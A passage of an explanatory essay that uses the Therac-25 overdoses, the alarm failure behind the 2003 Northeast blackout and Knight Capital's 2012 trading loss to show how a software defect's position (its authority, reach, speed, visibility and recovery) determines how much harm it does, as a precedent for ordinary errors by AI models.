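# Infrastructure software failures as precedents for ordinary AI errors with large consequences

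## Why the same software error can do little harm or a great deal

The software that runs power grids, stock trading, hospital equipment and airline operations contains mistakes. Most do little damage, but some have contributed to a great deal, and investigators found that these were mistakes of a common kind. Three such cases are the blackout of August 2003 in the northeastern United States and Ontario, Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012, and the outage of July 2024 that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Organisations now give similar roles to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which users adapt to many tasks. These models also make ordinary mistakes, so the older failures are an obvious place to look for precedents. Attacks, misuse and AI systems that pursue their own aims raise different questions.

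A program that holds a list of twenty items may, through a counting error, try to read a twenty-first. If the memory just past the end of the list holds a leftover value that the program can use, it may carry on without trouble, but if the program isn't allowed to read that address, it crashes. When the program is a photo viewer, a window closes and the user opens it again. Windows gives every ordinary application its own private memory, as Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains, so a crash in one doesn't affect the others or the operating system. The same error can also occur in a driver, the kind of program an operating system uses to control a device. If the driver runs in the kernel, the operating system's core, it shares memory with all the other code there, and a crash stops the whole computer.

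How much harm a driver error does depends partly on where the driver runs. According to Microsoft's *User-mode vs. Kernel-mode Drivers*, the company moved a class of drivers into the kernel in Windows NT 4.0 to make them faster. The drivers did the same job there, but a failure could take down the entire system, whereas outside the kernel it would have ended one process. Windows 2000 and later versions ran their native drivers of that class outside the kernel again.

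### Defect, failure, position

The miscount is a *defect*, a flaw in code, configuration or data. A defect is *latent* while it sits in a system without causing a failure. Defects often stay latent for years, and may go unnoticed until some input or event triggers them. A *failure* occurs when a system stops doing what it is there to do, whether or not anyone notices. "Error" is used loosely for any mistake, including one made by a person.

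Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie explains that a fault, once something activates it, produces an error inside the system, the error spreads until it becomes a failure, and the failure is in turn a fault for some other system. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, also count it as a failure when software meets a specification that described the job badly.

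A piece of software's *position* means what feeds it, what acts on its output, and what lies between that output and its effects on the world. Lewis and Petit use a related idea in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*. They place an electricity substation "upstream" of both the homes it supplies and the pumping stations that send those homes water. A household can therefore lose its water when a substation fails, even though no pipe connects the household to the substation.

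*Consequence amplification* occurs when an error does far more harm in one position than the same error would do in a position where something checks or limits its effects. The term is not established in safety engineering, and this working definition sets no threshold for "far more."

An error is amplified when it does much more harm in one position than it would in another that has some check or limit. The most informative comparison is with a position where the software does the same job under better protection, such as a driver running outside the kernel. Compared with a photo viewer, every defect in serious software is amplified, so that comparison is not useful. The definition also takes the error as given and ignores how often it occurs. A kernel driver may well get more testing than a photo viewer, in which case it will crash less often but still do more harm when it does.

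### What makes a position dangerous

A system's *authority* is what its output can cause without a further check. A thermostat wired to a boiler has more authority than a thermometer because it can turn on the heat without a person acting on the reading.

*Reach* is the number of machines, people or organisations that receive the same output or update. A wrong departure time in a letter to a friend makes one person miss the train, but the same error in the printed timetable affects everyone who relies on it.

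*Speed* is how fast harm builds up compared with how fast anyone can notice and stop it. A burst pipe, unlike a dripping tap, can flood the kitchen before anyone finds the valve.

*Visibility* is whether the people who depend on a system can tell that it has failed. A dead light bulb is obvious, but a smoke alarm with a dead battery looks like one that works.

*Recovery* covers what it takes to undo the error's effects and restore service, including whether the tools for doing so still work. Those tools may be intact but unreachable if access to them depends on the system that failed.

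Software usually ends up where a small error can do great harm because someone had a reason to put it there. Microsoft, for example, wanted faster drivers. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) argues more broadly that a firm selling infrastructure software does best financially when it embeds itself as deeply as it can in its customers' networks and runs as lean as it can, and that neither the firm nor its customers profit in the short term from redundancy. The essay, which appeared within a week of the outage, doesn't measure this effect, but its argument does explain why many little-known companies hold positions from which a small mistake can spread widely.

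### What amplification is not

Some defects are serious in themselves. A backup program that writes empty files fails at its only purpose, which would matter in almost any setting where somebody relied on it. The miscount in the list is trivial by comparison. But the harm a program does can vary independently of how wrong it is. A hopelessly broken program may do no harm because nobody acts on its output, and a nearly perfect one may do terrible harm in the one case it gets wrong.

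Amplification also differs from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. In *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues compared the definitions used across engineering and found that all of them include an initial event, a process of propagation, and escalating outcomes. In one of their examples, a bridge on I-85 in Atlanta collapsed in 2017, and the diverted traffic clogged other roads. No software error started that cascade. A software error can also do enormous harm at the first step, without any second system failing, so a cascade is only one way an error's consequences can grow. The review also distinguishes a cascade, which is an event, from "failure dependence", a standing relation between components that may never produce one. Position is closer to failure dependence, because it exists even when nothing is failing.

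In a common-cause failure, different items fail from the same direct cause within a fairly short time, and none of the failures is a consequence of another. This is the ISO definition, which the IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* entry reproduces for the drilling industry. The last condition rules out a cascade. Either kind of failure can disable several components at nearly the same time, as Xie, Lundteigen and Liu point out in *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems*, so people confuse the two. If one bad update stops a thousand computers, the failures have a common cause because the update stops each computer directly. The same incident can easily include a cascade as well, for example if a warehouse cannot ship because its computers are down and a shop then runs out of stock.

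Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, counts components as part of a common-cause event even before they fail, if they have deficiencies that would make them fail on demand. A backup computer with the same latent defect as the main one therefore offers little protection against that defect. Common cause is closely tied to reach, but it does not indicate how much harm an error will do. For example, a misspelt word in a menu can appear on a billion screens for one shared reason and do almost no harm.

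### Hard cases

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used software to directly control a beam strong enough to kill. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines, and between 1985 and 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. This may at first seem a poor example of a small error causing great harm, because any defect in such software seems serious in itself.

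*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator setting up an electron treatment typed "x", for X-ray, instead of "e". She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets. The routine that set them checked for edits only on its first pass, so it missed her correction and the beam kept its X-ray parameters. Another routine, running at the same time, used the corrected entry and set the turntable for electrons. Apparently no part of the software compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

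The prescribed dose was 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The console showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and a dose that was far too *low*. The operator had seen the machine pause many times without harm, and she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. In April, the same defect caused an overdose in a second patient at the centre, who died within three weeks.

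The University of Chicago trained students on an older model, the Therac-20. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the university, found that certain ways of editing the screen blew the fuses, and that the cause was the same bug behind the accidents. Leveson and Turner write that the error was "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

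Accidents seldom allow a comparison this close to a controlled one. The machines differed in other ways, but the bug triggered repeatedly in Chicago, so luck does not explain the difference in harm. The Therac-25 therefore counts as consequence amplification, and the objection that its defect was grave in itself fails. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, states the general principle that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and that safety depends on the context. The main change was in the software's authority. AECL had decided not to duplicate all the older machine's hardware protection and relied on software for more of it. Its 1983 safety analysis assumed that programming errors could be left out, and put the chance of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹. Visibility was also poor. Reach mattered little, since each machine treated one patient at a time.

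The protective circuits in the Therac-20 kept a software defect from hurting anyone, so nobody recognised it, and AECL's engineers reused routines from that machine in the Therac-25. A defect can go unnoticed in a system where it does little harm until someone moves the code to a system where it is dangerous.

The single bug does not fully explain the accidents. Leveson and Turner complain that earlier accounts blamed a software error "and stopped there". In January 1987 a different coding flaw gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. Repairing the Tyler bug alone would have left the machine just as dependent on its software. Leveson goes further and says, without giving a count, that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, meaning that engineers specified the wrong behavior, and hardly any from coding mistakes.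 If she is right, accidents that begin with a simple error in code or configuration are a minority, and lessons from them will not cover the rest.

The definition should also cover the operator's own slip. Typing "x" for "e" was a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays, and in a letter it would be only a typo. Signalmen and pharmacists held positions of this kind long before computers were used in them. Software mostly adds reach and speed. A pharmacist who misreads a decimal point endangers one patient, while a dispensing program with the same mistake in it repeats the dose for everyone until somebody stops it.

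Software that only informs people is a harder case. On most nights, a smoke alarm with a dead battery does no harm. When it does, the harm is the damage a warning would have prevented, so it depends on a fire with some other cause. This still fits the definition, provided the comparison is with a house where someone would have noticed the dead battery. But the alarm's share of the blame is much harder to work out than the Therac-25's, and the same difficulty arises with the 2003 blackout.

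| Case | Date | Defect in plain words | Position | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast blackout | 14 August 2003 | Two processes could change the same data at once, which sent an alarm program into an endless loop | Control room of an Ohio electricity company, whose operators relied on the alarms | Contributed to a blackout that hit about 50 million people |
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012 | One of eight servers lacked the new code, and a disused routine on it came back to life | Sent orders straight to the US stock market | More than $460 million lost in about 45 minutes |
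| CrowdStrike | 19 July 2024 | A program read a twenty-first item where it had only twenty | Windows kernel, on customers' computers around the world | About 8.5 million computers crashed; nearly 7,000 flights cancelled, on Raghavan and Schneier's figures |

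## The alarm failure in the 2003 Northeast blackout

The alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, operated no equipment, so it could do harm only by failing to warn the operators who relied on it. It failed on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, and the operators took about an hour and a half to realise it. By then trees had short-circuited three of the company's main transmission lines. Shortly after four o'clock the trouble spread beyond Ohio, and within minutes much of the northeastern United States and Ontario had no power. The next day the American president and the Canadian prime minister ordered a joint investigation, which published its findings in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

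### What the control-room software did

When a transmission line goes out of service, the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines and may overload them. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it could withstand the loss of any single line or power station. They depend on an *energy management system* (EMS) to do this. Devices in substations and power stations measure voltages and power flows, and report whether each circuit breaker (the switch that connects or disconnects a line) is open or closed. A central computer collects the readings, in some systems every few seconds, and can send commands back to the equipment.

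Nobody can follow all these readings at once, so the EMS includes an alarm program. It raises a status alarm when, for example, a breaker opens, and a limit alarm when a measurement such as a line's voltage leaves its permitted range. The Task Force compares these to a car's warnings that a door is open or the fuel is low. An alarm makes a sound, changes the operators' displays and adds a log entry.

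The *state estimator* calculates voltages and flows throughout the network. Raw readings cover only part of the network and contain errors, so the estimator fits them to a mathematical model that includes which lines are in service. If the model shows a line in service when it is actually out, the calculated flows won't match the measured ones, and the estimator may find no usable solution. A *contingency analysis* program starts from the estimator's solution and works out what would overload if one more line or power station dropped out. FirstEnergy had such a program, but its automatic mode had given trouble since 1995, so staff were supposed to run it by hand when they had doubts about the state of the system, and nobody consulted it that afternoon.

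The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across a region that included FirstEnergy's Ohio lines, should also have been able to see trouble coming. It had its own state estimator, which it still considered under development. Around 12:15 the estimator's results went wrong because its model showed another utility's line as working when it was not. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model, got a good solution at 13:00, and went to lunch without switching the timer back on.

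MISO's staff discovered around 14:40 that the timer had not been switched back on. By then a tree had knocked out another line in southern Ohio, and the model was wrong again. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that this line was in service, and the tools did not give a correct result until about 15:41. They returned to normal automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began. Forgetting the timer was an ordinary error unrelated to FirstEnergy's computers, but it removed an outside check on the company's operators on the same afternoon that they lost their alarms.

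### How the alarms failed

FirstEnergy's EMS was General Electric's XA/21, which the company had used since 1995 and last given a major update in 1998. Management had already decided to replace it. The alarm program had failed before, and one employee told investigators he wasn't surprised it failed again.

The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. FirstEnergy's analysis suggests that the alarm program then stalled while processing a single event, and new data accumulated until they overflowed the memory meant to hold them. Over the next ten minutes or so, some EMS terminals in outlying substations also stopped working. FirstEnergy thinks data had accumulated there too, though investigators could not establish why some terminals failed and others kept working.

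At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, because of the stall, the backlog to the terminals, or both. FirstEnergy's system automatically moved all the programs to a standby server. This is a good defence against a broken disk or a dead power supply, because the programs can continue from where they were on a healthy machine. But the transfer also preserved the alarm program's stall, and the backup server failed at 14:54.

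The main weakness was that the backup computer inherited the consequences of the first computer's failure. Both computers had the same latent defect, but only rare timing could trigger it, so a backup running the same code on fresh data would probably have worked. The backup system was designed for hardware failures, on the assumption that the software would be sound.

Both server failures automatically paged the company's IT staff. They restarted only the primary server, a procedure called a warm reboot, and finished at 15:08. Start-up checks confirmed that the computer and all the expected processes were running, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the operators whether any alarms were arriving.

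Investigators found no sign that IT had told the control room about the servers, either when work on them began or when it ended. FirstEnergy said that the IT staff did not know about the alarms until an operator raised them at 15:42. The Task Force was a little sceptical, since staff who knew that both servers were down would also have known that the alarm program ran on them. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, by NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, points out that nothing in the system checked whether the alarm program was working. Even with better communication, then, the support staff would not have noticed the failure during its first 40 minutes, from 14:14 to 14:54.

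A cold reboot, which shuts down and restarts every computer in the system, eventually fixed the alarms. A warm reboot had not helped, presumably because the corrupted data survived on another machine. After 15:42 the IT staff and the operators discussed a cold reboot but decided against it. The grid already looked precarious, nobody knew how long the reboot would take, and the operators would have had even fewer working tools until it finished. The decision was reasonable, but it left them without alarms until the early hours of the next morning.

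### What the operators heard

Transmission lines sag as they heat up, so designers leave space beneath them. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into that space. At 15:05 the Harding–Chamberlin line, carrying only 44% of its rated load, touched a tree and *tripped*, meaning its breakers automatically disconnected it. The Hanna–Juniper line tripped the same way at 15:32, carrying 88% of its rated load, and the Star–South Canton line at 15:41, carrying 93% of its emergency rating. Each loss shifted more power onto the remaining lines.

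The EMS went on collecting valid readings from FirstEnergy's grid and sending them to neighbouring organisations, and the operators could still control equipment through it. If they had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the grid's condition by going through the displays one by one. This would have been slow, especially during the part of the afternoon when both servers were down and a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take 59. Even so, NERC concluded that the operators would have had a chance to spot the loss of Harding–Chamberlin soon after 15:05.

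The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing important had changed, as it would on an ordinary afternoon. But there were signs that the alarm system had failed. According to NERC, the log would normally have printed scores of routine alarms over ninety minutes, but it printed none. Paper charts fed by the EMS kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and investigators found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this. One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written it afterwards, and there is no evidence that he mentioned the loss to anyone at the time.

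People outside the control room repeatedly phoned about problems. The Star–South Canton line briefly tripped and reconnected at 14:27, well before it finally failed. Five minutes later, American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring company that owned the other end of the line, called to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had no record of the trip. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that equipment at the site confirmed it, but the operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. From 15:35, a power station, another FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania and the Perry nuclear plant all reported disturbances. One operator began to suspect that something was wrong, but thought it was "somebody else's problem" because he was "not showing anything".

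The operator had reasons to doubt the calls. An alarm's silence is evidence of safety only if the alarm would have sounded in case of danger, and nobody had told the operators that theirs wouldn't. Each call described only part of the grid, and they weighed it against an alarm system that seemed to cover all of it. AEP's own staff attributed the Star–South Canton evidence to a "fluke" a minute after their second call. Some callers were also wrong. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault on the Eastlake–Juniper line when it had seen one on the nearby Hanna–Juniper line, and the operator could see power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper.

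The Task Force nevertheless found several faults with how FirstEnergy ran its control room. The operators kept separate handwritten logs and seldom passed on what callers had told them, and one of them worked across the hall from the others. FirstEnergy had given them no simulator training for emergencies, and the room had no map board, a wall display that many control centres use to show the state of every major line.

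At 15:42 one operator told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating: "I think we've got something seriously sick." Within minutes the control room began sending people to substations, because the operators no longer trusted their screens. They could have done this an hour earlier if they had known the system was broken. This is fairly direct evidence that the lack of any visible sign of failure mattered as much as the loss of the alarms.

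| Time | Control-room computers | Main transmission lines | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | | |
| 14:27–14:32 | | Star–South Canton trips and reconnects | AEP asks about it |
| 14:41 | Primary server fails and the backup takes over | | |
| 14:54 | Backup fails | | |
| 15:05–15:08 | Primary server restarts, alarms still frozen | Harding–Chamberlin trips | |
| 15:19 | | | AEP confirms the 14:27 trip |
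| 15:32–15:36 | | Hanna–Juniper trips | Perry nuclear plant and MISO call |
| 15:41–15:42 | An operator tells IT about the problem | Star–South Canton trips for good | Perry reports more voltage swings |
| 15:46–15:59 | Both servers down again during another restart | | Perry warns that it is close to tripping; PJM, a neighbouring grid coordinator, reports an overload on Sammis–Star |
| 16:05:57 | | Sammis–Star trips and the cascade begins | |

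### The cascade and its cost

When the three 345-kilovolt lines failed, their power shifted to smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which began to sag and fail at 15:39. Sixteen of these eventually failed, pushing power back onto the Sammis–Star line, the last 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the southeast, until it carried more than 120% of its rating. The line disconnected at 16:05:57 without touching a tree. A protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when its measurements indicate a short circuit, had detected very high current at low voltage and opened the breakers. The relay worked as designed, but its measurements under such a heavy load matched those of a distant fault.

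Until then, the operators might have prevented a wider blackout by deliberately cutting off some customers, although it is disputed how much working alarms would have changed. Afterwards, the failures soon spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Relays on line after line responded to the overload as the one on Sammis–Star had. Power surged around Lake Erie to reach customers in Michigan and Ohio, and the northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation of its own. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The cascade ended where the surges had weakened with distance, where denser or higher-voltage networks absorbed them, and where areas that had split off could match their own supply to demand.

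According to the Task Force, the blackout hit parts of eight states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the total cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's gross domestic product fell by 0.7% in August, the country lost a net 18.9 million working hours, and Ontario's manufacturing shipments fell by C$2.3 billion. These figures do not include deaths or injuries.

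The loss of the grid also affected emergency systems. At the Pickering nuclear station near Toronto, the pumps for high-pressure emergency cooling were unavailable for five and a half hours because their power supply failed when the reactors shut down. Canada's nuclear regulator later rated this a Level 2 event on the international scale, meaning a significant failure of safety provisions with enough backup left to cope. The regulator's staff could not open their emergency centre at first because the head office had no electricity. The Canadian investigators found that the shutdowns had put neither workers nor the public at risk. Pickering's last affected reactor did not return to the grid until 29 August.

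### Two processes writing at once

The cause of the stall stayed unknown for weeks. The Blaster worm began spreading across the internet three days before the blackout, and GE did not at first rule it out as the cause, even though the XA/21 did not run on Windows. About half a dozen people at GE Energy worked through the alarm routine with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. The routine made up about a million of the system's four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*.

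The alarm program failed because of a *race condition*, a defect in which the result depends on which of two activities happens first. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that two processes had been competing for one data structure, and that a coding error in one of them allowed both to write to it at the same time. This corrupted the structure and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The processes could collide in this way only during a window of milliseconds.

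Unum did not describe the structure, but a simple list shows how a collision can produce a loop. In this example, three alarms are waiting in memory, each with a note attached. The first alarm's note points to the second, the second's points to the third, and the third's reads "end". A program works through the list by following the notes until it reaches "end".

1. Process B copies the whole record of the first alarm, including its note pointing to the second, because it wants to update the time on it.
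2. Before B has finished, process A moves the first alarm to the back of the list. It marks the second alarm as the new start, changes the third alarm's note so that it points to the first, and changes the first alarm's note to "end".
3. B now saves its copy. The time is right, but the old note comes back with it, so the first alarm points to the second again.
4. The list runs from the second alarm to the third, to the first, and back to the second. No note reads "end" any more, and a program that follows the notes will go round for ever.

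Each process's actions would have been correct on their own. Programmers normally prevent such collisions with a lock, which makes one process wait until the other has finished. Without a lock, the software still works if B makes its copy after A's changes. This is nearly always what happens, so the defect can pass repeated tests. Even tests with identical alarms may give different results, because the order of events inside the computer also depends on delays that nobody controls.

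GE's engineers reproduced the failure in a laboratory in Florida by adding delays to the code while they fed alarms into the program. The delays lengthened the period in which the collision could occur. The engineers found the cause about eight weeks after the blackout. GE then sent a patch to all its XA/21 customers, more than 100 utilities around the world, whether or not they still paid for support, and included a tool to repair any alarm logs that the bug had damaged. The company said that the flaw had not appeared anywhere else.

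### What three million hours without a failure can show

Unum said that GE had tested the software exhaustively, including with third parties, and that customers had run it for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. He doubted that more testing would have found it. Three million hours is about 342 years, which would be an excellent record for a single machine.

To see what the record can guarantee, suppose that the bug triggers at random at a constant rate of *λ* failures per hour. The probability of running for *T* hours without a failure is then *e*^(−*λT*). A very high rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record. Take as an upper limit the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

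*e*^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *λ* ≈ 3/*T*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *T* = 3,000,000 hours, the 95% upper bound is 3/3,000,000, or one failure per million hours.

A utility that runs its system all year accumulates 8,760 hours, so at this rate it would have one such failure every 114 years on average. A hundred utilities would accumulate 876,000 hours a year, which gives about 0.9 failures a year and a 58% chance of at least one. GE's record was therefore compatible with one of its customers losing its alarms to this bug in more than half of all years.

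The calculation gives only an upper bound, so the true rate may have been far lower. Three million hours were too few to justify much confidence about the customers as a group, though the calculation does not show that GE was careless. To establish at the same 95% level that all hundred systems together would average less than one such failure in ten years, GE would have needed every system to run for thirty years without one, and few vendors leave a product unchanged for that long.

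These figures rest on assumptions, most of which probably make the software look more reliable than it was. The failure rate may not have been constant. The Register describes the trigger as an unusual combination of events and alarm conditions, so quiet hours may hardly have tested the code. If the bug could occur only in the busiest 1% of hours, the record contains 30,000 relevant hours instead of three million, and the upper bound on the chance of failure rises to one in 10,000 for each busy hour, when operators most need their alarms.

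The count also assumes that customers would have noticed and reported every failure. This failure gave no warning, and an alarm program that froze on a quiet night and came back after a routine restart might never have been counted. The zero also refers only to this bug. FirstEnergy's alarms had already failed on other occasions, and any such failure leaves operators without alarms, whatever the cause.

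Experts disagreed about what to conclude. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organisation, thought that code this complex would always contain faults that no test catches. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed the makers of critical systems for ignoring a large body of research on building dependable software, and recalled a small flaw that had spread through AT&T's telephone network in 1990. Design rules that never let two processes write to the same data at once would be a better response than accepting such faults as inevitable or doing more testing of the same sort. They would remove the whole class of error, including the rare cases that no practical amount of testing will reach.

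Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, argued that the industry should prioritize likelier problems because a failure like this one is so rare. That is reasonable for this bug once GE had patched it, but it is a weaker reason to neglect software failure in general, because a large system can contain many defects that are each this rare.

### Mandatory standards and a monitor for the alarms

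NERC found seven violations of its standards leading up to the blackout, including that FirstEnergy's monitoring equipment could not adequately alert operators to important changes. A rule about alarms therefore already existed, but compliance was voluntary and NERC could not penalize violations. The rules also had no detailed requirements for monitoring and testing the EMS. The Task Force listed enforcement first among its recommendations, and Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

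A specific requirement for alarm programs took much longer. In 2008 an industry task force on best practices recommended that operators know whether their alarms are available. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (2015), a draft of standard TOP-010-1, covered the companies that operate transmission systems and those that balance supply with demand. NERC's petition for approval cited the 2003 blackout and a 2011 outage in the Southwest as background. The federal energy regulator issued an order on the standard in September 2016, according to a NERC filing that November. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) says the drafting team planned for the requirements to take effect 18 months after approval. On that schedule they took effect in 2018, more than fourteen years after the blackout.

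The standard's fourth requirement is for an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the alarm program fails. NERC imposes a parallel duty on regional coordinators such as MISO. The notice must go to the operators themselves, so it no longer depends on IT staff remembering to tell them. An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), written for a revised version of the standard, explains that the drafters removed the word for clarity. The monitor may be part of the same system, provided that it keeps working when the alarm program stalls. In Ohio, the alarm program stalled at 14:14 and its server failed at 14:41, so even a monitor on the same server would have had 27 minutes to notify operators.

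NERC gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples, which are programs that check for a regular signal from another program and send a warning when it stops. FirstEnergy's start-up checks at 15:08 found the alarm process running, but it was in an endless loop, so a heartbeat that only confirmed that the process was running would not have helped. A monitor that sent the alarm process a harmless test event every minute and checked for the resulting alarm would have exposed the stall almost at once.

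## The deployment error that cost Knight Capital $460 million

Unlike FirstEnergy's alarm program, Knight Capital's order router could do harm without anyone at the firm acting, because it sent orders straight to the US stock market and Knight was bound by the resulting trades. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it made about four million unwanted trades in roughly 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause.

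Knight was a broker-dealer in Jersey City, which means it traded shares both for customers and for itself. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed public account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them.

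### Parent orders and child orders

A customer who wants to buy 1,000 shares may not find a single seller offering that many at a good price. A company's shares trade on several exchanges and other venues at once, each with a limited number on offer at any moment. A broker's *order router* splits the customer's order, called the *parent* order, into smaller *child* orders and sends them to venues where shares are available. When a child order is matched with a buyer or seller, the completed trade is called an *execution*. The router has to detect when the parent order is complete, because an exchange receives only the child orders and will process any extra one as a genuine order.

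Knight's router, SMARS, handled at least one percent of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight checked for mistaken orders before they reached SMARS, in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some customer orders inside the firm. SMARS then created new orders from the ones it received. Almost nothing checked these new orders on their way to the exchanges, so a mistake in the router could go straight to the market.

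### A counter that no longer counted

SMARS contained a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other code could still call it. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disabled the counter within Power Peg, but nobody noticed because nobody retested a function that was no longer in use.

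The SEC did not publish the code, but a simple example shows how moving a counter can have this effect. Suppose a program repeats three steps: it sends a child order for 100 shares, adds any executed shares to a running total, and stops if the total has reached the size of the parent order. With a parent order for 1,000 shares, it stops after ten full executions. Now suppose an engineer moves the second step so that it runs only once, before the program sends any child orders. The program still checks the total after every child order, but the total stays at zero, so the program never stops.

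Power Peg's defect stayed latent for seven years. Leaving the code in place must have looked harmless in 2003, when it still worked. But engineers keep changing the software around dormant code, and when a change breaks that code, no visible failure alerts them. Deleting Power Peg would have removed the problem for good. Retesting it in 2005 could also have revealed the defect, as the SEC pointed out, though few teams would want to spend time testing a function they had stopped using two years earlier.

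### An old flag with a new meaning

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start its Retail Liquidity Program, a trading scheme for orders from individual investors, on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved the scheme only on 3 July. Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part, and intended this code to replace Power Peg in SMARS.

The router needed some way to recognise orders for the new program. Knight reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched on Power Peg. What a "yes" did now depended on which version of the code a server was running:

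| Code on the server | Order with the flag at "no" | Order with the flag at "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Ordinary routing | Power Peg, which could no longer stop |
| New | Ordinary routing | Retail Liquidity Program |

The SEC does not explain why Knight reused the flag. Engineers often have a practical reason to do so, because a new flag may require changes to every program that reads or writes the orders. Reuse is safe only if no server running the old code ever receives an order with the flag set. If Knight had created a new flag, a server with the old code would probably have ignored it or rejected the order. Knight would then have had some mishandled retail orders, which a broker can correct within hours.

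### One server out of eight

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers, a few at a time over successive days, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight did not require a second technician to review it. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and installing code, but there were none for SMARS. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the episode.

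Knight's method resembled a staged release, in which a company sends a change to a small group first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. But the exchange's program had not started yet, so presumably no live order carried the flag during those days. Knight could use the early stages to check that the new code did not disturb ordinary trading, but not to find out what a flagged order would do. All eight servers were due to receive such orders for the first time on the same morning.

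### The morning of 1 August

Some orders for the new program came in for trading before the market officially opened at 9:30. SMARS processed them, and at about 8:01 an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight's staff. The messages mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

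The SEC considered the 97 e-mails a chance to find and fix the fault before trading began. They were, but the chance was weaker than one might expect from so many messages. A reader would have needed to remember what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it, and to wonder why it appeared in the router's messages at all, when the word "disabled" might even have been reassuring.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

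While processing 212 parent orders, the defective code generated about 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 18,900 executions per parent order and nearly 1,500 per second, each for about 100 shares. The SEC describes the customers' orders as small but doesn't give their sizes. If they averaged 1,000 shares, Knight traded almost 1,900 times as many shares as its customers had asked for.

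The effects were immediate. Dozens of stocks rose and fell sharply for no apparent reason, according to the Associated Press (2012), and shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14. The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than ten percent and Knight's executions made up more than half the trading volume.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up at the opening in the "33 Account", which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where these came from. Unlike the operators in Ohio, who had no clear sign that their alarms had failed, Knight's staff could see that something was badly wrong, but they had no automatic control to stop it.

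### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology team tried to find and fix the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

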